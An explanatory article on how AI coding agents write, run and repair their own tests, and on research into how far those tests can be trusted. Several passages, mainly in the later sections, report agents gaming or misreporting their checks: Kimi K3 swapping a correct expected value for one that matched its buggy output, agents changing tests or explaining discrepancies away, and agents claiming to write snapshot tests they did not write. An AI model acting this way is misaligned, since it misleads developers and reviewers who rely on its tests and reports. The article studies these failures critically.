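# AI coding agents that write and run their own tests: how far their work can be trusted

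## How a coding agent writes, runs and repairs tests

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It calls tools to read files, edit code and run commands, receives the results, and continues until it outputs a message that the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The model only produces text, and a program around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, passes back results and sets limits. Both companies also call the scaffold a harness.

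Much of the loop is testing. A software test is a short program that runs another program and checks the result. Programmers have long written tests for their own code, to show that a new feature works and to notice quickly when a later change breaks it. Agents now write and run tests too, and often stop once the tests pass.

### The loop

A run begins with a user's request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the scaffold puts the request into a longer text, the prompt, along with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex adds: which folders the agent may write to, whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, and the current directory.

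The model takes in this prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text in its prompt to work from, so it can't use a file's contents or respond to a test failure unless the file's text or the failure message is in the prompt.

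Anthropic gives an example that takes four passes. The request is to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. On the first pass the model asks to run the tests, and three failures come back. It then reads the source file and the test file. On the third pass it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth reply contains only text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." (Anthropic counts each pass as a turn. For Bolin a turn is everything between the user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of tool calls, so the two companies' turn counts do not compare.)

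The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, even if tests have failed or the agent has run none. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users, says the model stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information, and describes the product as "something it believes works". A scaffold can also stop a run when it reaches a limit on turns or spending. Anthropic's software labels such a run an error, but labels a run that the model ended normally a "success", whether or not the code is correct.

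A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the prompt approaches that limit during a long run, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that the summary keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A test written late in the run may need to check those instructions.

### A worked example

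Suppose an online shop charges every order in full:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    return total
```

The owner asks an agent to take 10% off orders of 100 or more. That request is the specification, the written statement of what the software must do.

The agent first inspects the code. It sends a search command, and back come the text of this function and of an existing test, in which a programmer recorded that an order of 50 costs 50. It then edits the function. What goes in is the request plus the text it has just read, and what comes out is a changed file:

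```python
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

Next it writes a test:

```python
def test_order_of_100_gets_discount():
    assert amount_due(100) == 90
```

The line that begins with `assert` is an assertion, which states an expected result and fails if the program gives a different one. The agent calculated the 90 from the specification by taking 10% off 100.

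To run the tests, the agent sends a command to pytest, a common tool for running tests in Python. The output is text:

```
>       assert amount_due(100) == 90
E       assert 100 == 90
E        +  where 100 = amount_due(100)
1 failed, 1 passed
```

The old test still passes and the new one fails, which programmers call a red run. The scaffold puts the output into the prompt, so the model can now find the mistake. The code gives the discount only to orders greater than 100, so an order of exactly 100 missed it. The agent changes one line to correct the comparison.

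```python
    if total >= 100:
```

It runs the tests again, and the output is `2 passed`. The model then replies without a tool call, saying that it has added the discount and that all tests pass.

Two of the agent's choices made this work. First, it tested an order of exactly 100, the only amount at which `>` and `>=` give different answers. A test of an order of 150 would have passed from the start, with the fault still in place. (Measures of how much a set of tests would catch include coverage, the share of code lines or branches that the tests execute, and mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail.) Second, the agent repaired the function. A failing test shows only that the code and the assertion don't match, so the agent has to decide which of them to change. If it had typed 80 instead of 90 in the test, correcting the test would have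 been the right repair. But changing the 90 to 100 would also have made the test pass, and the shop would still be overcharging for orders of exactly 100.

### Old tests, throwaway tests and tests that stay

The example contains one test that a person wrote before the agent started and one that the agent wrote. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They point out that existing tests written by people reflect a project's conventions and what its developers intended. An agent's own tests can reveal unusual cases and help locate a fault, but a wrong expectation in one of them can misdirect the repair.

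Many of the agent's own tests are throwaway. To check the discount, an agent might write a few lines that print the price of orders of 99, 100 and 101, read the output and never use the file again. Such a script often has no assertion. Chen and colleagues contrast `print(result)`, which shows a value, with `assert result == expected`, which checks it. A wrong price won't make a print statement fail, so the model has to detect the error from the output.

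Agents that write tests tend to do so over much of a run. Chen and colleagues analysed recorded runs of six models. In the runs that included test files, the agent wrote the first about two-fifths of the way through, on average, and the last about four-fifths of the way through. So agents often write tests after they have read a good deal of the code, and perhaps changed it. The scaffold in that study left the decision to write tests almost entirely to the model, since the only advice on testing in its standard prompt was a line recommending that it try edge cases.

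Other tests stay in the codebase. The agent submits them with its change in a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews before merging it, and from then on they run whenever anyone changes the code. Developers expect many of these tests. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how features grew in 53 open-source projects and found that each step changed a median of 426 lines of source code and 416 lines of tests. A test that an agent leaves behind affects later work more than a throwaway script does, because the next agent to open the project will find it among the existing tests and may well treat it as a record of what the developers wanted.

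### Oracles, hidden tests and SWE-bench Verified

Every assertion needs a source for its expected value. Software engineers use the word oracle for whatever determines whether an output is right. It can be a specification, a reference program whose answers people already trust, a person, or a proof checker. In the discount example, the specification is the oracle, and the agent only copies one of its consequences into the assertion. If the agent copies it correctly, the test is as authoritative as the specification.

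Researchers therefore grade an agent's finished work with hidden tests, which the agent never sees, rather than relying on the agent's own tests. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI stopped using it to measure leading models in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed", but newer benchmarks still follow its design.

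Each SWE-bench task starts from a real issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A developer had already resolved the issue with a pull request that contained both a fix and tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the benchmark grades an agent on the same issue. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests, and has to edit the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in, so they check the new behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if both sets pass. The agent may write its own tests while it works, but they don't affect the grade.

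The shop example shows why both sets are necessary. "An order of 100 costs 90" is a fail-to-pass test, because the original function returned 100. "An order of 50 costs 50" is a pass-to-pass test. An agent that took 10% off every order would pass the first test and fail the second.

Hidden tests can be wrong too, and SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to deal with that. OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague description and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks.

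One of OpenAI's examples of a bad task comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to make the function give a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen. They had chosen those words in a discussion the agent could not see, and the agent could not have worked them out from the user's report.

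One task that survived OpenAI's screening comes from sympy, an algebra library. The issue reported that a function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the new test checks that the function now handles that text. The reviewer gave the test the best possible rating. Any correct solution would pass, but so would a patch that handled this expression and no others like it, because the added line tests only one input. OpenAI mainly screened for tests that were too strict, rather than too lax.

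### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents have become much better at passing hidden tests. When SWE-bench appeared in 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of its issues, and agents now resolve more than 70% of the Verified tasks, according to Wang and colleagues. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the screening that produced the Verified set removed many tasks that were close to impossible. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, from October 2026, uses larger tasks, in which the agent receives a document describing a feature and has to build its first version in an existing project. The strongest agent they tried, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, passed the hidden tests for 83.6% of these first versions.

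Companies report work on a much bigger scale. In June 2026 Anthropic relayed an account from the payments company Stripe that the model Claude Fable 5 had made a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. In November *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited the successor models with helping Anthropic's own engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic published both accounts and sells the models, though the accounts fit the direction of the independent measurements.

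One of those measurements is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to express difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in March at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to find the limit. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6, and METR has added much longer tasks.

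Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the latest results, models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, because training by trial and reward works best there. They do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding what to test and what the right answer would be seems to depend more on judgement than writing the code does, although designing an evaluation for researchers is much harder than writing a test for a shop discount.

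Most everyday requests come without hidden tests. The agent gets a sentence or two of specification and perhaps some older tests, writes the code, and then writes tests for it. A pass shows that the code and the assertions agree with each other, but not necessarily that they match what the owner asked for. In the discount example they did match, because the agent took the 90 from the owner's sentence. The agent's final report would have read the same wherever the number had come from.

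## What agents test when left to themselves, and whether it helps

People who ask an agent to fix a bug seldom say how to test the fix, so the model usually decides. Chen and colleagues studied whether and how six models tested their fixes in 5,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of the runs, the six models each attempted all 500 tasks with the standard prompt. In the other 2,000, the researchers asked four of the models to write more or fewer test files.

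### How often agents write tests

With the standard prompt, the models' habits differed enormously:

| Model | Tasks with new test files | Issues resolved | Prints per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 5.4 |
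| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in only 12 of its 500 tasks, yet it resolved almost as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote test files in 418. The three models that most often wrote tests resolved the fewest issues, but the tests may not be the reason, because these models differ in many other ways. It is fairer to compare each model's successes with its own failures, and the differences in how often it wrote tests are small. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84.9% of the issues it resolved and 79.7% of those it didn't. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the figures were 97.5% and 97.8%.

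To get the 2.4% figure for GPT-5.2, Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. The count leaves out runs of the project's existing tests and snippets of code tried directly on the command line, so GPT-5.2 may have tested more than the figure suggests.

Agents ran their new test files more often on issues they failed to resolve (6.45 times per issue) than on issues they resolved (4.82), probably because the unresolved issues were harder. An agent that can't find the fault keeps editing and testing, so many test runs may be a sign that it is stuck.

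Most of what agents put in these files doesn't check anything. The five models that wrote enough files to analyse produced 44,196 print statements that reveal a value and 8,796 assertions, about five prints per assertion. Agents probably print more because a print needs no expected value. An agent that has just opened an unfamiliar project often doesn't know what a function should return, but it can print what the function does return. In each model's files, 70% to 78% of the prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or part of an object. Chen and colleagues connect this with program comprehension, in which the agent runs the code to find out how it works.

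When agents did write assertions, more than half of the assertions they wrote required one exact value. If an agent copies that value from the program's own output, it also copies any mistake in that output.

### Asking for more tests, or fewer

To see whether the test files made a difference, Chen and colleagues changed the prompts, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any. GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most. In 466 of the 500 tasks, it wrote a test file where it had written none before, but it resolved 359 issues with each prompt. Gemini resolved 5 fewer than before, DeepSeek 9 fewer and Kimi 13 fewer, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

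The costs changed much more. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Without new test files, Kimi used 49.0% fewer input tokens per issue and DeepSeek used 32.9% fewer. When GPT-5.2 had to write tests, it used 9.0% more input tokens and its output grew by 19.8%. Gemini's costs barely changed, perhaps because it already wrote test files in most tasks.

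These results don't prove that the test files were useless. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32 fewer issues resolved without the files to 6 more, so the files may have helped it resolve a fair number of issues. Both models that stopped writing test files could still run the project's own tests. SWE-bench tasks also come from mature projects that already have many tests, where one more file probably adds less than it would in a new project.

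Although GPT-5.2's total did not change, with the new prompt it resolved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. Its tests may have helped with some issues and misled it on others. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so some results would have changed even if the old prompt had been repeated. It's impossible to tell how many, because the study includes only one attempt per task with each prompt.

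### Asking for a particular technique

Chen and colleagues asked for a test file and left its contents to the model. A user can also ask for a particular kind of testing, as the programmer Dan Luu has often tried. Luu spent a decade at the processor company Centaur, where engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and relied on randomly generated ones, and acknowledges a bias towards that approach.

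In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), Luu argues that agents make thorough testing easier than ever but test badly unless a person guides them. Programmers who care about testing told Luu that the tests agents write by default are between worthless and marginally useful. Em Chu, a compiler engineer, called them "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". People who had barely tested before were much more enthusiastic, which makes sense, since a few weak tests are a big improvement on none.

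In September 2026 Luu tested whether simple instructions would help. Luu had Codex, running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, implement the data compression format Zstd in the programming language Rust. Luu compared 26 prompts. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, as in "Use test-driven development". Four more conditions supplied a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a much higher setting, and scored it by the share of runs that passed all the hidden tests.

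The main techniques, and what the agents typically did when the prompt named them, were as follows:

| Technique | What it involves | What agents mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Writing a failing test first, then the code that makes it pass | Wrote twice as many tests, but often avoided the hard cases |
| Fuzzing | Running the program on many random inputs to provoke crashes or wrong results | Sent in random bytes, which the program rejected |
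| Property-based testing | Stating a rule that must hold for every input, and letting a tool search for an input that breaks it | Stated a few simple rules; with one tool, 63 of 160 runs checked only one |
| Metamorphic testing | Changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output | Checked sensible relations, but away from the usual bugs |
| Differential testing | Giving the same input to two independent programs and comparing the results | Wrote the same thing twice, with the same bug in both |
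| Mutation testing | Planting faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them | Wrote ordinary tests and planted few faults |
| Snapshot testing | Saving a correct output and comparing later outputs with it | Hardly used it |
| Formal methods | Proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, obeys a rule | Proved simple facts that had little to do with the likely bugs |

No instruction produced a big improvement. The prompt without any advice scored above average, and test-driven development scored below it.

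The shop discount shows why naming a technique may achieve so little. A property-based test might check that the amount due is never more than the order's total. The faulty function, with `>` where it needed `>=`, satisfies that rule for every order, so a tool could generate a million orders without finding the mistake. Property-based testing supplies the inputs, but somebody still has to think of a rule that the mistake would break.

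Luu's agents often failed at this. A Zstd program has to handle some sequences of bits in reverse order, and agents often got the order wrong. They then tested with palindromic inputs, which are the same forwards and backwards, so a program that didn't reverse the bits still passed. Another part of the format divides data into four streams. Agents told to use test-driven development were more likely to test this with four identical streams, which a program can pass even if it mixes the streams up. These agents had more tests than agents given no instructions, but more of these agents failed the hidden test for this feature. Yossi Kreinin, who commented on Luu's results, suggested that a programmer who writes tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard.

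The formal methods failed in a similar way. Verus is a tool for proving that Rust code matches a specification, but the agents that had it didn't use it on their actual code. Some of their proofs were vacuous. One assumed that three numbers were above zero and no greater than a limit, then concluded the same thing. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the conclusion is worth proving. Other agents used automatic solvers to prove facts about a calculation, then put a different, incorrect calculation in the program.

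Most of the inputs agents generated for fuzzing exercised only the code that rejects bad files, because random bytes are almost never valid Zstd data. Agents generated random inputs with a proper structure in only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, but half of those runs found real bugs, some far from trivial.

Luu warns against taking the ranking of the conditions seriously. The instruction "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher than no instruction, though the agents seemed to behave the same way in both conditions. A popular skill for testing Rust code scored almost as well as no instruction, but only because of 16 runs in which the agent opened the skill late or never, all of which passed every hidden test. The agents that did follow the skill scored below average. Even 160 runs can therefore give a misleading score, and many people judge a skill after trying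 it a few times.

Other reasons for caution are that Luu wrote the experiment up quickly and that some striking early results turned out to come from errors in the set-up. The experiment also used one model and mostly one task. Test-driven development did poorly on a second task too, based on the specification of an email protocol, but both tasks start from unusually precise documents. The tests themselves are better evidence, because Luu could see palindromes and empty proofs in them regardless of the scores.

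### Instructions that tell the agent something new

When Luu prompted the agents to identify the risky parts of the program, they usually chose well, but they lacked a way to get from a risk to an input that would expose it. Luu spent a couple of minutes writing a skill to address this, with instructions to list likely mistakes before writing any code and, for each one, to find a check that would give different results for the right and wrong versions. Luu also recommended asymmetric inputs and values on both sides of a boundary. An order of exactly 100 in the shop example is a check of this kind.

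This skill scored highest of all the conditions, but Luu doesn't consider it ready for use. In one run, the agent correctly listed bit order as a risk, worked out the rule a second time and audited its code. It still tested the program with a palindrome, which reads the same in either bit order, and the program was wrong.

Luu gets better results by staying involved. Luu advises helping the agent set up a sound testing structure, then reviewing what it does and correcting it in a few sentences. Agents can add to a good structure without much supervision. Jamie Brandon, another programmer, told Luu about agents that claimed to be writing snapshot tests while writing ordinary ones. On a different project, Brandon got reasonable tests after moving them into a separate package and leaving written instructions to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface.

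In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports that an agent can write a fuzzer that finds real bugs in most projects within minutes, but that it overlooks basic kinds of input until a person explains how the inputs should vary and combine. Luu hasn't managed to build a testing loop that improves itself without outside feedback, such as users' support tickets, to reveal what the tests miss. Fuzzers and agents also raise false alarms, which Luu reduces by having several agents independently check each reported bug. This is one practitioner's experience, though Luu says everyone who tried the approach found bugs.

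A small experiment also suggests that giving an agent facts about the code helps more than giving it a procedure to follow. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that can run on a home computer. They measured regressions using pass-to-pass tests, which pass before a change and should still pass after it. With the ordinary prompt, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of these tests. When it was told to write tests before changing the code, they broke 9.94%. When it also received a file listing which existing tests belonged to which source files, they broke 1.82%. The number of issues resolved hardly changed, at 31, 31 and 29 respectively.

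These percentages depend on very few tasks. With the test-first instructions, 683 of the 799 broken tests came from four patches that broke every old test in their task. Nearly all of the improvement from the list came from two tasks. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the ordinary patch had broken 80 tests, and with the list the agent submitted no patch. Under all three prompts, about a third of the patches broke at least one test. The idea behind the list is still sensible, because an agent can't run every test in a large project and may not know which ones its change affects.

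Larger studies have also found that instructions about testing can change what agents do without improving the outcome. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses an evaluation in which the instruction files that developers keep in their projects could make agents run more tests but not resolve more issues.

A scaffold can go further and enforce the procedure. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) did this for agents that build web applications from written requirements. With MiniMax M3, every test-driven workflow produced more accurate applications, on average, than the same agent working without one. With Qwen3.5, the benefit was inconsistent. That model had to interpret the test results as well as write the code, and it often misinterpreted them. These errors led to needless repairs and used up the feedback allowance before the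 agent reached the real defects.

### Tests that choose between patches

Generated tests can be useful even when many of them are wrong. The best example is a system that Kuang, Tao and colleagues built to resolve GitHub issues (*REAgent*, 2026). They started from the fact that an issue is often a poor specification, because people write issues to talk to each other and leave a lot out.

REAgent first explores the code and writes a structured requirement, with headings such as steps to reproduce the problem, expected behaviour and criteria for success. From this it produces a patch and, separately, ten test scripts. Each script checks whether the patch fixes the problem and whether other behaviour still works. The patch's score is the share of scripts it passes, and the system accepts a patch that passes all ten. If the patch fails any of them, another agent looks for conflicts, omissions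 and ambiguities in the requirement, and the system revises the requirement, the patch and the tests. After at most four rounds it submits a patch based on the requirement that led to the highest score.

One of the issues concerned how Django, a framework for building websites, handles compressed files whose names end in `.Z`. The issue didn't include Python's name for that kind of compression. An agent working from the issue alone assumed the name was "Z", and its patch was wrong. REAgent's requirement included the correct label for such files, and REAgent's patch worked.

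Kuang and colleagues tried the system on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, it resolved 46% of the sample from SWE-bench Verified, while the best of five other methods resolved 35%. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, the figures were 21% and 11%. The system cost about $1.47 per resolved issue, against $1.05 for Trae-agent, the strongest competitor overall. These success rates are low by the standards of late 2026, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger model.

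To measure how much the tests contributed, the researchers replaced them with a model that judged the requirement by reading it. The share of issues resolved fell by 7.67 percentage points on average, and the share of patches that could be applied to the codebase fell by 24.67 points. So part of the benefit may come from trying to run the patch, which would expose a malformed one even if the tests are poor.

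The tests were often wrong. Kuang and colleagues judged each script against the developers' fix. They counted a script as correct if its tests of the bug failed before the fix and passed after it, and its tests of old behaviour passed both times. When they simply asked the models for tests, between 10% and 16% of the scripts met this standard, depending on the model and benchmark. After four rounds of REAgent, between 31% and 56% did. The scripts can help to rank patches even when many of them are wrong. A script that wrongly fails every candidate lowers all their scores equally, so the order stays the same, and a few good scripts can move the best candidate to the top.

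REAgent's tests differ in two ways from the files that Chen and colleagues studied. They come from a written requirement, so they are less likely to repeat the patch's mistakes, although a misunderstanding in the requirement will affect both the tests and the patch. The scaffold also uses the test results to decide which requirement to keep and when to stop, whereas in an ordinary run the model can print a value, misread it and carry on.

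Tests used to filter out bad patches also reject good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives figures from SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs. Of the patches that its generated tests let through, 47.8% were correct, but the tests let through only 20% of the correct patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, found the same problem with newer models on difficult tasks. Tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones.

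Tests that wrongly reject correct patches do less harm when there are more candidates. If several of twenty patches are correct, a system can reject half of the correct ones and still choose a good one. But when an agent has only one patch and it is correct, a false alarm may lead the agent to start repairing code that already works.

Models may learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on recorded repairs, then trained other versions on recorded runs of test writing as well. They picked the runs whose tests best distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The version trained on the most test-writing data improved at both fixing bugs and writing tests. It resolved 71.84% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.53%, and 63.30% of a version of the benchmark in several programming languages, up from 55.08%. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps. However, it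 was trained on roughly three times as much text as the repairs-only version, so some of the gain may have come from the extra volume.

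## Why an agent's tests repeat the mistakes in its code

In the discount example, the agent took its expected value from the owner's request, and the test exposed the mistake. Now suppose the agent writes the same faulty function, with `>` where the request needs `>=`, and then looks at the function to decide what the test should expect:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
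    return total

def test_order_of_100_pays_full_price():
    assert amount_due(100) == 100
```

The agent has chosen the right input, an order of exactly 100, but the test passes because its expected value matches the code's wrong result.

### The oracle problem

Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling what a program should do, as opposed to what it does. The problem is older than language models. EvoSuite and Randoop, two earlier tools that generate tests automatically, typically record what the program does now and use that as the expected result. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) explains that such tests assume the current version is correct. They can detect a later change, but not an existing fault.

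A language model could do better because it can also read the request, but it can still go wrong in two ways. It may take a test's expected value from the code, by reading the code or by running it and copying the output. Or it may misread the request and repeat the misreading in both the code and the test. An agent that takes "100 or more" to mean "more than 100" will write the wrong test even if it never looks at the code. Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests prevents copying, but it doesn't correct a misreading.

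### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much harm it does to write the code before the tests. They took short Python tasks from three benchmarks and had five models, none among the strongest of 2026, write ten solutions to each. They kept only solutions that gave wrong answers on the benchmarks' own tests, excluding programs that crashed or failed more than half of those tests. If a task still had several faulty solutions, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The remaining faults were therefore fairly hard to find.

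Each model then wrote tests under two conditions. In one, it continued the conversation in which it had written the faulty program, much as a coding agent does. In the other, it started a new conversation with only the task description. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

Tests from the new conversation detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. The detection rate was lower for tests written after the code in all five models, by between 7.9 and 17.7 percentage points. Every program in the experiment was faulty, so these figures don't show how often an agent's finished work is wrong.

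To find the cause, Konstantinou and colleagues gave the models the description, the code or both in new conversations. Adding the code to the description reduced detection by 13.2 points on average. Detection with both was within 1.9 points of detection with the code alone, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code whenever they had it.

Tests written from the description detected the most faults, even though they were often less likely to run the program on an input that triggered the fault. This suggests that their expected values were better. The number of tests doesn't explain the result. Neither does coverage, since Claude Haiku 4.5's tests executed about 97% of the lines whether it wrote them from the description or after the code.

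None of the three prompting techniques the researchers tried made up for the effect of seeing the code. With the code in view, fault detection was 15.5 points lower than with the description alone when models summarised the code first, and 13.4 points lower when they reasoned step by step or answered questions meant to reveal errors in the tests. The questions led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but it still detected fewer faults.

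*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) also found that models wrote substantially more tests that treated a bug as correct behavior when they saw the buggy code than when they saw the corrected code. Only 2.98% of the tests they wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

Even buggy code can help a model write correct tests when there is no other description of what the code should do. Bodicoat and colleagues took tests that exposed real bugs in Java projects, removed the assertions and asked two older models to supply new ones. Accuracy was 41% when the models saw only the rest of the test, and 54% when they also saw the whole class containing the bug. Part of the gain may have come from fewer assertions failing to compile, but a class can also contain clues to what its developers intended. In one example, a comment described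 the result as a "deep copy", meaning that later changes to the original would not affect it, but the code made a copy that did change with the original. A model that followed the comment could write the correct assertion.

### Tests that protect a fault

A wrong test can do more damage if it stays in the project. Suppose a customer later complains about paying full price for an order of exactly 100, and another agent changes `>` to `>=`. The function is now correct, but `test_order_of_100_pays_full_price` fails. This looks like a regression to an agent that doesn't know the test's history, especially since the test's name suggests that somebody decided on full price. The agent might undo the repair instead of correcting the test.

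Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, use the term "fault-enforcing" for such tests, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the corrected code. To measure how common they are, the researchers took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in the code, such as a changed comparison or constant. They kept only faults that the project's tests missed but a model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and a list of the differences, with up to six turns to write a passing test that covered the changed lines.

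Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest gave the same result on the faulty and correct code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the error occurred, so repairing the check would make the test fail.

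Many test-generation tools contribute to the problem by keeping a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that reveals a fault fails on that code, so the tool rewrites it or throws it away. The study contains some fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that were still failing when the model ran out of turns. They recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code, which is how a developer would treat it.

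Wrong tests also tend to stay wrong as a project changes. The researchers followed each fault and its test through as many as 49 later pull requests. By the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed despite the fault, and almost all the others had left the study because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

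An agent with a clear request should do better than this, because the model in the experiment worked from code, with no statement of what the change was for. The faults were also artificial, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The results therefore don't establish that 8% to 17% of all tests written by agents enforce a fault. But the study shows that tests people never checked can survive months of ordinary development.

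### One misunderstanding, used twice

More capable agents that are given detailed specifications also repeat their code's mistakes in their tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested six models on 17 tasks in finite-element analysis, in which engineers calculate how an object bends or stretches by dividing it into many small pieces. Each task came with a written description of the physics, inputs and outputs. The models worked in two scaffolds that let them run and revise their code.

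In 71 (28.5%) of the 249 completed submissions that failed the benchmark's checks, the researchers found that the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an assumption the agent had never validated. In a task about how a metal hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misinterpreted one property of the material in both the program and its calculation of the expected results. The program passed the agent's own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

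Other weaknesses were more common. The tests left out relevant cases in 73.1% of the failed submissions, and in 70.3% the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. Many submissions had several of these weaknesses.

In 30 submissions, the agent dealt with a discrepancy by changing the test or explaining the result away. In another hardening task, Kimi K3 first calculated the expected stress correctly and independently of its program, then replaced that check with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output.

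These counts depend on judgements by AI models. Three models classified each case, and a fourth decided the 145 on which they did not fully agree. The percentages also cover only failed submissions, so they don't mean that 28.5% of all the agents' tests shared an error with the code.

A shared assumption can also make a check too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write programs that judge whether other agents' solutions are valid. Across 19 models in the same scaffold, these programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones.

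In a task about a bug in the database code of Django, a web framework, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that rejected any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. Nothing in the task justified this rule, and one of Django's ordinary source files has that name. The agent tested its checker with a correct patch, but that patch edited a different file, `query.py`. After some technical repairs, the checker accepted this patch and rejected two bad ones. It then rejected all four correct patches in the hidden tests because they all edited an `__init__.py` file.

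Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that its checker accepts a solution it expects, but never tests whether the checker's other conditions are necessary. A useful test would have changed something the task allows to vary, such as which file contains the repair. Testing more patches to `query.py` would not have helped.

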